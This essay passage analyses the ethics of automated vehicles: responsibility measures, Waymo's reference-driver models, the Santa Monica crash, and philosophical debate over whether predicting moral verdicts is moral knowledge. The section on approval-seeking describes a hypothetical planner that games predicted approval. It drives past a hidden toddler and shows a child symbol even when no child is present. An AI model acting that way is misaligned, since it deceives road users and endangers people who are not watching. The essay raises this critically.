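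Another flaw appears when two agents close in on a third standing between them. Each of the two scores zero, because the third would have been trapped even if only one of them had come. An older measure, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, handles this better. It sets an agent's responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's act made the difference. Here k is 1, because the other agent would have had to stay away, so each of the two is half responsible.

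When people assign blame, they also consider what an agent knew and why it acted. George and colleagues deliberately leave both out of their measure, so a driver who blocks a cyclist out of spite gets the same score as one who blocks her by mistake. The measure also ignores how the situation arose, so a driver who caused it ten seconds before the calculation starts can receive a low score. They regard causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame, and suggest using high scores to select scenes for experts to examine.

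Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame averages an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. If a driver believed there was a 10 per cent chance that a child was behind a van, and she would be fully responsible for hitting a child who was there, her blame for driving on is 0.1. To apply this measure to an automated vehicle, someone has to decide what counts as the vehicle's beliefs. The probabilities in its prediction system are a reasonable candidate, but an observer on the pavement can't see them.

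### A simulated careful driver

People who imagine a better driver after a crash usually leave the details vague, as does British law's standard of a competent and careful driver. Anyone defining a reference driver has to specify those details.

In June 2026, Waymo announced a model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it said it uses to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. The research behind it is in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low. A fish, for example, expects and prefers to be in water, so it acts to stay there.

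The simulated driver prefers to keep her speed, stay in her lane, steer and brake gently, and avoid collisions. She begins with a plan that suits those preferences. Several times a second, the model goes through these steps:

1. It estimates how the other car is moving from how fast the car's image grows in the driver's eye. She can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so she may miss a distant car's braking at first.
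2. It generates many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that follow norms such as staying in lane and giving way. If the other car is already breaking a norm, the model relaxes this assumption.
3. It works out how badly her current plan would turn out on those paths. This is her surprise.
4. It adds the surprise to a running total. She keeps her plan until the total reaches a threshold, and then looks for a new one.

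The running total explains why people react faster to some dangers than to others. Suppose the threshold is 10. If the car ahead brakes hard and produces 5 units of surprise every tenth of a second, the driver makes a new plan after 0.2 seconds. If the danger builds slowly, at 1 unit every tenth, she does so after 1 second. In one of the paper's simulations, she needs 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead is braking, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise, and 0.2 to move her foot to the brake pedal.

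Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three situations, each with one other vehicle: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car veers into the driver's lane, or a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. They adjusted the model by hand to fit human data from the first two situations, then ran it unchanged on the third. The data for the third came from a Canadian driving simulator, with 26 human responses for each of two versions. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the humans'. Both the model and the humans mostly avoided a crash when the turning car started from rest, but often crashed when it didn't stop before turning.

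When the oncoming car veered in at an intermediate angle, most human participants crashed because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The simulated driver also reproduced this weakness, crashing in 82.3 per cent of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6 per cent.

When the simulated driver no longer assumed that others follow norms, it reacted sooner to the turning car and avoided nearly every crash. But it also became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything that every car was physically able to do. People can drive at a normal pace only because they expect others to keep the rules, and that expectation makes them react late when someone doesn't.

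### What a company's benchmark can settle

Waymo (2026) describes its model as a benchmark of a "careful, competent human driver", but the paper shows only that the model resembles the people who took part in driving studies. They were presumably paying more attention than the average commuter, but nobody selected them for being careful. A model that crashes in four runs out of five, because people do, describes people well. Whether it is also a good standard depends on how much better society wants a machine to drive than a person, which driving data cannot show.

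The published tests are also narrow. The other car never reacts to the simulated driver, the human data come mostly from English-speaking countries, and no pedestrian appears. Schumann and colleagues say the model would need more perceptual variables to represent how people notice someone stepping into the road from the side.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with her eyes on the conflict. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), the company built this benchmark to perform better than the typical human driver. Scanlon (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts that began with someone else's risky behaviour. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and NIEON 84 per cent, so the software left less than half as much risk. With only 16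 conflicts, a difference of two collisions could be luck, but the software also did better on injury risk in every conflict.

Such a comparison can determine whether a vehicle reacted better than a specified model in a specified conflict. Unlike a juror's imagined comparison, it can be repeated. The company has released research code for the new model for non-commercial use, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it. But to check what the model implies about a particular crash, they would also need the vehicle's recordings, and someone has to decide when the simulation should begin.

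### A child in Santa Monica and a cat in San Francisco

The starting moment mattered when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the vehicle braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, by Waymo's account, the child walked to the pavement and the company called the emergency services. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model was probably NIEON, since the paper on the newer model came out months later.

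If both speeds are right, the difference is large, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

But the comparison assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph when the child appeared. NHTSA (2026) notes that the crash happened within two blocks of a primary school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

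For a rough calculation, suppose the Waymo and an attentive human driver would both brake at 7 metres per second squared, and that the Waymo took 0.2 seconds to start braking. The reported speeds then imply that the child appeared about 5.1 metres ahead and that the human would have taken about half a second to start braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
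|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 17 mph | 0.2 s | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| Attentive human, driving more slowly | 10 mph | 0.5 s | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The slower driver has worse reactions than the Waymo but doesn't touch the child. The exact distances depend on the assumed braking and delay, but at the reported speeds a human driving at 10 mph stops in time for any values of these, as long as everyone brakes equally hard. This shows that the company's figure is about reactions, while a parent at the school might be asking about speed. It doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast.

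Waymo says its new model can represent this kind of anticipation, in which a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict at all. The model would therefore be well suited to a test on a street full of double-parked cars and schoolchildren.

Three months before the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo had run over KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away, but the New York Times later published footage of a woman crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out.

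After the Santa Monica crash, the most visible response came from officials. NHTSA opened an investigation, and KQED reports that California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol met the company to review the crash. Nobody asked the public the same questions about both events, so the difference in reaction doesn't show that people cared more about a cat than about a child. The events also differed in outcome, since KitKat died and the child walked away. KitKat was also a neighbourhood celebrity, and many cats killed by human drivers get no shrine.

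The woman beside the car may have affected people's judgment most. Anyone who watches the footage can imagine a human driver who would have seen her crouch and waited, just as De Freitas and colleagues' participants imagined a better driver. Imagining a better driver is harder in the Santa Monica case because it requires thinking about speed and sightlines. A model that predicted outrage from the severity of human injuries would not have predicted the shrine.

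### What experts think people will accept

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. From the experts' answers, they identified thirteen categories of reasons for how a vehicle should drive. One is social legitimacy, which means acting in ways that other road users see as fair, courteous and appropriate.

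The experts had different ideas about how an automated vehicle should behave. One said it should stop at a red light even when there is no danger, because this shows integrity and respect for shared norms. Another wanted it to understand how people apply the rules in practice, including when they informally break them. A third said it must avoid anything that looks threatening, whatever it is actually doing. Several thought local custom should affect how it yields, though one warned against copying unsafe habits, such as ignoring the rules at roundabouts.

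The interviewers then showed the experts a version of the narrow road in which an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Many distinguished what the vehicle would do from what it should do. Most of those who expected it to stay behind the cyclist cited the law or safety. Only one, the expert on the legal side of automated vehicles, said it *should* stay behind. Several said it should overtake, because following could frustrate the passenger, hold up traffic and make the cyclist uncomfortable. One remarked that human drivers would find it "stupid" to refuse to pass when the lane was empty.

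By contrast, the members of the public who answered Reed and colleagues' survey mostly wanted a self-driving bus to stay behind the cyclist. The survey asked about a bus rather than a car, and people who approve of a rule in a survey may still get angry at a vehicle that follows it in front of them. Even so, the difference is a reason for developers not to rely on a few experts to judge what the public will tolerate. The interviews are better evidence of which considerations a predictor should include than of how people weigh them, and Suryana and colleagues warn that interpretations may vary between cultures and regions.

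### What a predictor of verdicts would need

To predict what the driver behind will think of the sudden stop, a vehicle first needs to estimate what he saw. This part largely exists. The vehicle has a map of the vans and knows roughly where his eyes are, so it can work out that the toddler was probably hidden from him. It also needs to know how he would judge the stop with and without that information. The two combine like this:

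chance of disapproval = (chance he saw the reason × disapproval if he saw it) + (chance he didn't × disapproval if he didn't)

Suppose 5 per cent of people disapprove of a hard stop when they can see the toddler, and 80 per cent when they can't. If the driver behind had a 10 per cent chance of seeing her, the chance that he disapproves is (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.8), or about 73 per cent. For someone on the pavement with a 95 per cent chance of seeing her, the chance of disapproval is about 9 per cent.

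The 5 and the 80 are much harder to find. They depend on local norms, on whether the observer had to brake, and on how he feels about machines. Language models can give a first guess at the average answer, but they may be badly wrong about a particular kind of driver. George and colleagues' measure could be used to calculate the share of the observer's options that the vehicle took away, once someone specifies which move he expected.

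A prediction also needs to specify which judgement it covers. A passenger may think a stop was right and still find it so unpleasant that she never rides again. A prediction that she "approves" would correctly describe her moral verdict but be useless for predicting whether she will return.

The largest gap is in checking the predictions against real encounters. A developer could ask people who have just encountered one of its vehicles what they thought of its driving, or show local residents clips filmed from several positions in the street. If the software predicts a 73 per cent chance of disapproval in each of a thousand such cases, about 730 of the people should disapprove. Without that test, the developer's formula may be plausible, but its numbers are invented, like those in the formula above.

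Public verdicts are even harder to predict, because most people didn't witness the event. They judge a headline, a company's statement or eight seconds of video, and may change their minds when a second video appears. When KitKat went under the car, no planner could have determined that he was famous. A company might learn from such cases which kinds of harm cause an outcry, but there will be few of them, and each one changes what people expect.

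### When seeking approval makes driving worse

Suppose that a developer solves all this and adds predicted disapproval to the cost function:

cost of a path = danger + μ × chance that someone disapproves

μ sets how much approval matters. Suppose that, on the street with the vans, braking hard has a danger score of 2, because the car behind might hit the vehicle, and driving on has a score of 6, because the toddler might step out. The planner includes only the reaction of the driver behind, who has a 73 per cent chance of disapproving if the vehicle brakes and a 5 per cent chance if it drives on. With μ at 1, the total is 2.73 for braking and 6.05 for driving on, so the vehicle brakes. With μ at 10, the totals are 9.3 and 6.5, so it drives on past the toddler to avoid disapproval from a driver who can't see her.

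The developer could include the father's opinion, but the same problem arises whenever the person at risk isn't watching. A cyclist who doesn't notice a close pass won't disapprove of it, so a planner that optimizes for approval has less reason to avoid endangering people who aren't watching.

A company's data on approval also depends on which road users can make their disapproval known. Horns would be the easiest source of data, since microphones can pick them up all day. But drivers have horns, while cyclists have at most a bell and people with pushchairs have neither. A fleet that learned from horns would pull away sooner and squeeze past more often, and its measured approval would rise even if cyclists and pedestrians disapproved.

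A vehicle can also gain approval by changing what people believe. It could show a child symbol on its rear window when it brakes for a child. If the chance that the driver behind understood the reason rose from 10 to 60 per cent as a result, the chance that he disapproved would fall from 73 to 35 per cent, and his belief about the reason would be true. But the symbol would reduce disapproval just as much if there were no child. A planner rewarded for approval but not for honesty would learn to show it every time the vehicle braked, at least until drivers stopped believing it.

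Predicted verdicts are still useful if they rank below safety. In a rulebook, predicted disapproval could decide between paths that are about equally safe, so that the vehicle picks the one other people find easier to understand. A strong prediction of disapproval can also alert the developer to something the cost function has left out. If parents keep objecting to the speed of cars outside a school, they may have noticed a risk that the planner scores too low.

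Some of what looks like disapproval is harm. A cyclist frightened by a vehicle close behind her is worse off whether or not she blames anyone or complains, so her fear should count directly in the cost function. When a vehicle brakes for a toddler, the irritation of the driver behind also counts, but much less than the toddler's life. The vehicle should brake just as hard the next time, even if that driver remains convinced that it stopped for nothing.

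## Whether predicting moral judgements amounts to moral knowledge

Suppose a vehicle could predict without error how any observer would judge any manoeuvre. It would predict that the father would approve of the hard stop beside the parked vans and that the driver behind wouldn't. The vehicle would then have complete descriptive knowledge of people's judgements, but it might still not know whether braking was right.

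The two verdicts conflict, so the vehicle needs something besides verdicts to choose between them. The software could favour better-informed observers, such as the father, who saw more than the driver. That doesn't help on the narrow road, where people can know the same facts and still disagree.

Some philosophers think a machine lacks something more basic than a way to choose between opinions.

### Whose decision it is

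In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a case he calls "Life-support". Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam, an only child who loves his father, has to decide what the doctors should do.

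A friend tells Adam about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of experts. Adam enters the details, does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

The app is very close to the perfect predictor, with ethicists in place of road users. Sparrow thinks Adam was foolish to use it, and he contrasts him with two other people. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles has his car repaired on an engineer's advice. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow for doing so. Sparrow explains the difference roughly like this:

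1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who has to make it.
2. The weight of moral advice depends on the life and character of the person giving it.
3. A machine has no life that could give its words weight, and it can't feel remorse.
4. So a machine can neither face a moral decision nor give real moral advice.

The evidence for the first premise is that Adam can't hand over his decision. If he later thinks the app was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he did. Sparrow also thinks a person's character and history can be part of the dilemma, but he doesn't mean that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and both be right.

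Giving way at a junction doesn't seem personal in this sense. It has more in common with Brian's mortgage than with Adam's father. A driver who wants to pull out of a side road when a motorcyclist is coming along the main road has to wait, whoever she is. A passenger's advice to wait is as good from someone who has never driven as from a driving instructor. And nobody will think the driver shallow if she waits simply because a sign requires it.

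Sparrow could reply that the decision has two aspects, as he says of practical decisions generally. Anyone could work out who should go first, but the moral responsibility is the driver's. If she pulls out and kills the motorcyclist, she will have to live with it, and a vehicle's software won't. That is true, but it concerns who is responsible for a mistake and doesn't show that a machine couldn't get the answer right, or know it.

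A few driving decisions are more like Adam's. When someone driving a badly bleeding friend reaches a red light at an empty junction, what they owe that friend is part of deciding whether to wait. A robotaxi carrying the same passenger has no obligation of friendship to consider.

In support of the second premise, Sparrow notes that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. He adds that people couldn't tell a wise machine from a foolish one, because they judge whether a speaker is wise or glib partly by the speaker's face, voice and past. This is persuasive about advice for Adam, but the cyclist wants the vehicle to give her enough room, not advice, and testers can check whether a vehicle does that.

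It is plausible that a wrongdoer must be capable of remorse. Sparrow says it would have to make sense to us that guilt could blight a machine's "life", or that forgiveness could transform it, and he struggles to imagine this ever being true. But it is less plausible that moral knowledge requires remorse. Someone whose medication has dulled all his feelings for a month still knows that he shouldn't run people over. Sparrow might reply that this man learned it when he could still feel remorse, which no machine has ever felt. That would make remorse part of how people learn right from wrong, but Sparrow would need a further argument to show that there is no other way to learn it.

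Sparrow concludes that if machines can't be ethical, human beings do all the ethics involved in using AI, including on the roads. Designers or users are responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they couldn't anticipate, and when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use it. This view fits the fact that developers choose the weights and training data. But an engineer sets a passing distance perhaps with forty colleagues, for a cyclist none of them will meet, and if moral decisions belong to particular people, it is hard to say whose decision this is.

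### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim that nobody can write morality down as rules, but they also have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. It starts from just war theory, which holds that a state needs a just cause for going to war and must also fight because of that cause. They extend this requirement to everyone who decides matters of life and death. Since an autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons, they think there is a serious objection to letting it decide whom to kill.

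*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happened from the reasons for which someone acted. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains why he missed it, but he didn't miss it for that reason. Similarly, a vehicle's programming and the presence of a toddler between vans explain why the vehicle braked, but they may not show that it braked for her sake.

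*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the case on which Purves and colleagues rely most. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invader, perhaps because he loves following orders. He doesn't regard harm to other people as a reason against doing anything, though he isn't a sadist. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and obeys all the rules about whom he may attack and how much force he may use. Purves and colleagues argue that people who are uneasy about sending him to war should be equally uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

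They hoped this argument would count against weapons but not driverless cars. Dombrovszki replies that automated vehicles also sometimes make decisions about life and death. Weapons, unlike cars, exist to attack people. But even passing a cyclist puts her at some risk of death, so if the argument works at all, it seems to apply to ordinary driving.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Philosophers often say that both do the right thing but only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. A vehicle that leaves a cyclist enough room could likewise act rightly without deserving credit.

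The sociopath is still disturbing, but perhaps only because nobody would trust him to keep obeying the rules if his orders changed, which is a worry about reliability. Even if people could be certain that he would always obey the rules, many would still feel uneasy, and Purves and colleagues could say that this unease is about his reasons. But they accept that other considerations can outweigh the objection. On the road, a large enough reduction in deaths would surely outweigh it, since few people would accept a greater risk of losing a child in order to have a driver who cared about her instead of a machine that didn't.

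Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that soldiers don't always act ideally either, so a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons may be preferable. Some drivers also act for the wrong reasons, such as passing cyclists closely to punish them for being on the road. An automated vehicle has no such spite, but one that learned from those drivers might still copy their close passes.

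### Whether good conduct is enough

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe a less demanding standard, functional morality, in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. A machine has functional morality if it can itself detect morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. This falls between full moral agency and what they call operational morality, which a childproof safety catch on a gun has because its designers have done all the moral thinking in advance. A speed limiter would be another example of operational morality, while a vehicle that recognises a child near the kerb and slows down has some functional morality, even without remorse or a good motive.

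*Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* takes the similar view that robots working without human supervision need only behave in ways that people can assess as right or wrong and that conform to the relevant norms. James Moor, a philosopher who defended machine ethics as a field of research, goes further in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He says he believes that robots may someday act *from* ethical principles as well as according to them, at least in limited situations.

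Kant's distinction between duties of right, or justice, and duties of virtue offers a principled reason to ask less of a car than of a friend. A duty of right requires conduct that is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, and people can fulfil it from any motive. A duty of virtue also concerns a person's ends and motives. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) argues that people who build moral machines, including self-driving cars, should concentrate on duties of right.

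Giving way, for example, is a duty that drivers can fulfil whatever their motive. A court that fines a driver for failing to stop at a crossing doesn't ask whether he would have stopped out of kindness. An examiner passes a learner who stops every time, even if she does it only to get her licence. It would be odd to demand a better motive from a vehicle than from human drivers.

Functional morality is therefore probably enough for deciding whether a vehicle may drive, provided that its conduct is reliable. It doesn't follow that the vehicle knows what is right, since a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without knowing anything about comfort. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins claim that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life. A developer could ignore this if understanding didn't affect behaviour,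 but it might do so in untested situations.

### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why it is. She describes understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it would be wrong to pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare, because she may wobble into the car's path. Someone who understands this can do six things, at least in the right circumstances:

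- follow the explanation when another person gives it
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that the pass would be wrong when told that the cyclist may wobble
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for instance about a man on a stepladder at the roadside
- give the reason when told only that the pass would be wrong
- give the right reason for a similar conclusion, such as the one about the man on the stepladder

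A learner can lack some of these abilities and still know that she should leave a metre and a half, because her instructor told her to. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". It can pass on knowledge but usually not understanding, which people have to develop through practice.

A vehicle that acts on predicted verdicts is like this learner, except that it has millions of instructors. Hills thinks a virtuous person would rarely rely on pure moral testimony, since acting for the right reasons normally requires grasping them. But she accepts that some people should rely on it, and discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising the less obvious cases. Jones argues that when women he knows tell him a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

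*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding. It argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but doesn't show that anyone would do better by ignoring reliable testimony. This seems right for vehicles. If cyclists report that a car close behind them is worse than a short delay, a developer would be foolish to dismiss their reports just because the vehicle can't work out the reason for itself.

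Julia Markovits goes further and argues that acting on moral testimony can have moral worth. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has good reason to take it and can act for that reason. Hills replies that the doctor responds directly to evidence about the medicine, while the patient responds only to what the doctor says. She thinks Markovits has trouble explaining the equivalent difference between someone who sees why an act is right and someone who takes that person's word for it.

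The difference matters most in situations nobody has met before. Imagine that a company starts selling a guide robot for blind people that rolls three metres ahead of its owner and tells him through an earpiece where to walk. One of the first owners is crossing a street when an automated vehicle arrives, and the gap between him and the robot is just wide enough for the vehicle to drive through. The vehicle's software has learned from thousands of human judgements that people don't much mind if a car cuts in behind a delivery robot, but no one has ever given a judgement about a guide robot.

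Someone who understands why drivers shouldn't come between a blind person and his guide dog would also wait for the man with the robot, because he relies on it to get across just as he would rely on the dog. Applying the same reason to a new case is the fourth ability on Hills's list.

By assumption, the perfect predictor also gets new cases right, so it knows what bystanders would think if the vehicle drove through the gap. But the bystanders have never seen a guide robot either, and they may see nothing wrong. The vehicle would then have correctly predicted a mistaken verdict. Its developer could have it predict what bystanders would think after someone explained the robot to them, but the software would have to select the facts that mattered, and doing that well takes much of the understanding that prediction was supposed to replace.

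The predictor might acquire some understanding by varying a scene. It could remove the cyclist's wobble, check whether the predicted disapproval falls, and build a list of reasons. With enough of these tests, it might develop most of the six abilities. But it would learn why people disapprove of an act, which isn't always why the act is wrong. In a town where drivers resent stopping for black pedestrians, it would find that a pedestrian's skin colour affects how strongly people disapprove when a driver doesn't stop. To reject skin colour as a good reason, it would have to evaluate the town's attitudes as well as predict them.

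In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's account and argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. If she is right, a vehicle that had this ability in new situations would not need a separate ability to explain its judgements. But she also criticises Hills for failing to account for the importance of first-hand experience in achieving moral understanding. A cyclist who has felt a lorry brush past may understand close passes better than someone who has only read about them, and a vehicle has never had that experience.

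### What the halting problem shows

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, gives a mathematical argument against machines that infer moral principles from examples. He thinks a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in time to act on it. He argues that a result Alan Turing published in 1936 means nobody can guarantee this for such machines.

Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and derives a contradiction. If there were a checker, a programmer could use it to write a program, D, that works like this:

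1. D runs the checker on D itself.
2. If the checker's answer is that D will stop, D runs forever.
3. If the checker's answer is that D will run forever, D stops.

The checker is wrong in either case, so it can't exist.

Passamonti applies Turing's theorem to a military drone on its way to strike enemy aircraft at a base. Civilians gather near the target, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never finishes, it will carry out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti concludes from the theorem that nobody can build a "Moral Checking Machine" to confirm beforehand that the drone will always reach a decision.

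The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof that a particular program will finish. A typical driving network, for example, will finish because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic. Passamonti emphasises that people can't interpret what such systems have learned, but they don't need to do so to know that the arithmetic ends.

A planner can also have a time limit. Suppose it must produce a path every tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres. If the search hasn't finished by then, a timer stops it, and the vehicle uses the best acceptable path found so far. If there isn't one, the vehicle brakes in its lane. Engineers can prove that this planner always produces an answer as long as the hardware works, and they don't need to solve the halting problem to do so.

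Passamonti could object that braking by default isn't a moral decision, because he says an agent that fails to reconsider and lets its earlier plan continue isn't acting morally. That is a good reason not to build a drone that strikes by default. But designers who know that a search may run out of time can choose a safer default, such as aborting the mission or stopping the car.

He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. People sometimes freeze, and nobody can guarantee that a particular driver won't. If a moral agent needs such a guarantee, there may be no human moral agents either.

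A time limit guarantees an answer, but not a good one. If ten road users each have five possible moves, there are 5^10, or nearly 10 million, combinations of moves. A planner can't examine all of these in a tenth of a second, so it might miss the one that matters. Human drivers have the same problem and consider far fewer combinations. Passamonti mentions work by Stenseke on the computational complexity of ethics, which is more relevant to a planner than the halting problem.

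### What would make a verdict true

Whether a perfect predictor of moral judgements would have moral knowledge also depends on what moral facts are, if there are any. This question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that the aims of building an AI that makes moral judgements depend on metaethics.

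If drivers in a valley pass cyclists with a hand's breadth to spare and the cyclists no longer complain, a perfect predictor of moral judgements would predict that nobody disapproves.

Some philosophers think moral facts are independent of anyone's opinion. If they are right, the predicted verdicts are at best evidence about whether close passes are wrong, like the testimony of witnesses. A result by the Marquis de Condorcet shows how good such evidence can be. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With a 40 per cent chance each, that falls to about 2 per cent. A vehicle that predicted the majority's verdict perfectly would be equally confident in its predictions in both cases.

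The people in the valley don't judge independently either. They grew up with the same customs, and most of them encounter cyclists while driving, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Sparrow's example of slavery shows how badly a whole society can go wrong. Where people are reliable, though, a vehicle could perhaps gain moral knowledge from their verdicts, as the learner does from her instructor. But the vehicle would need some way to tell where they are reliable, and predicting more of their opinions wouldn't provide one.

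Others think moral facts are relative to a society, so that an act is right in the valley if the valley's norms permit it. Predicting verdicts is then almost the same as knowing what is right there, but people can misapply their own norms when they have the facts wrong, as the driver behind the braking vehicle did. Predicting the verdicts people would give if they were fully informed would avoid that mistake. On this view, if the valley's norms permit close passes, the vehicle knows that close passes are right there.

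This makes knowledge easy to get, but it has the unattractive consequence that a cyclist who campaigned for wider gaps would be mistaken about what is right until she had persuaded enough people. It is also unclear which society counts. The valley's cyclists may have different norms from its drivers, and a vehicle that crosses the valley may belong to a company on another continent.

The choice between these views also affects what a test of a vehicle's ethics could measure. LaCroix and Luccioni draw on metaethics to argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, can't measure how ethical an AI system is. If a test counts people's verdicts as the correct answers, a perfect score shows that the system agrees with those people, but under some views of morality it doesn't show that the system is right.

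A third group of philosophers thinks people construct moral facts by agreement. In most versions of this view, moral facts depend on what people *would* agree to under fair conditions, so their actual verdicts are only evidence. The valley's cyclists may have stopped complaining because nobody listened. If they and the drivers had to choose a passing distance without knowing who would be on the bicycle, they would probably choose a wider gap. A vehicle that could predict this imagined agreement would know what is right, because the agreement makes it right. But, as with virtual bargaining, its designers would first have to decide which conditions are fair.

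On other versions, only an actual agreement counts, so there may be nothing to know until people have made one. The philosopher Dasgupta claims that the ethics of AI is more invented than discovered, and on the road this is partly plausible. A close pass frightens a cyclist and can kill her, whatever people agree. But no one had settled how long a fleet of automated vehicles may hold up traffic behind her, because until recently there were no such fleets. If people have to invent an answer, a vehicle can predict which one they will choose, but it can't yet know that it is right.

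A fleet's own driving may influence what people judge acceptable. Suppose a company predicts that people will come to accept vehicles that wait behind cyclists, and it programs all its vehicles to wait. Five years later, drivers are used to it, and most say that waiting is right. The prediction came true partly because the company acted on it. If the company had instead predicted that people would come to accept close passes, and had programmed its vehicles to squeeze past cyclists, that prediction might also have come true.
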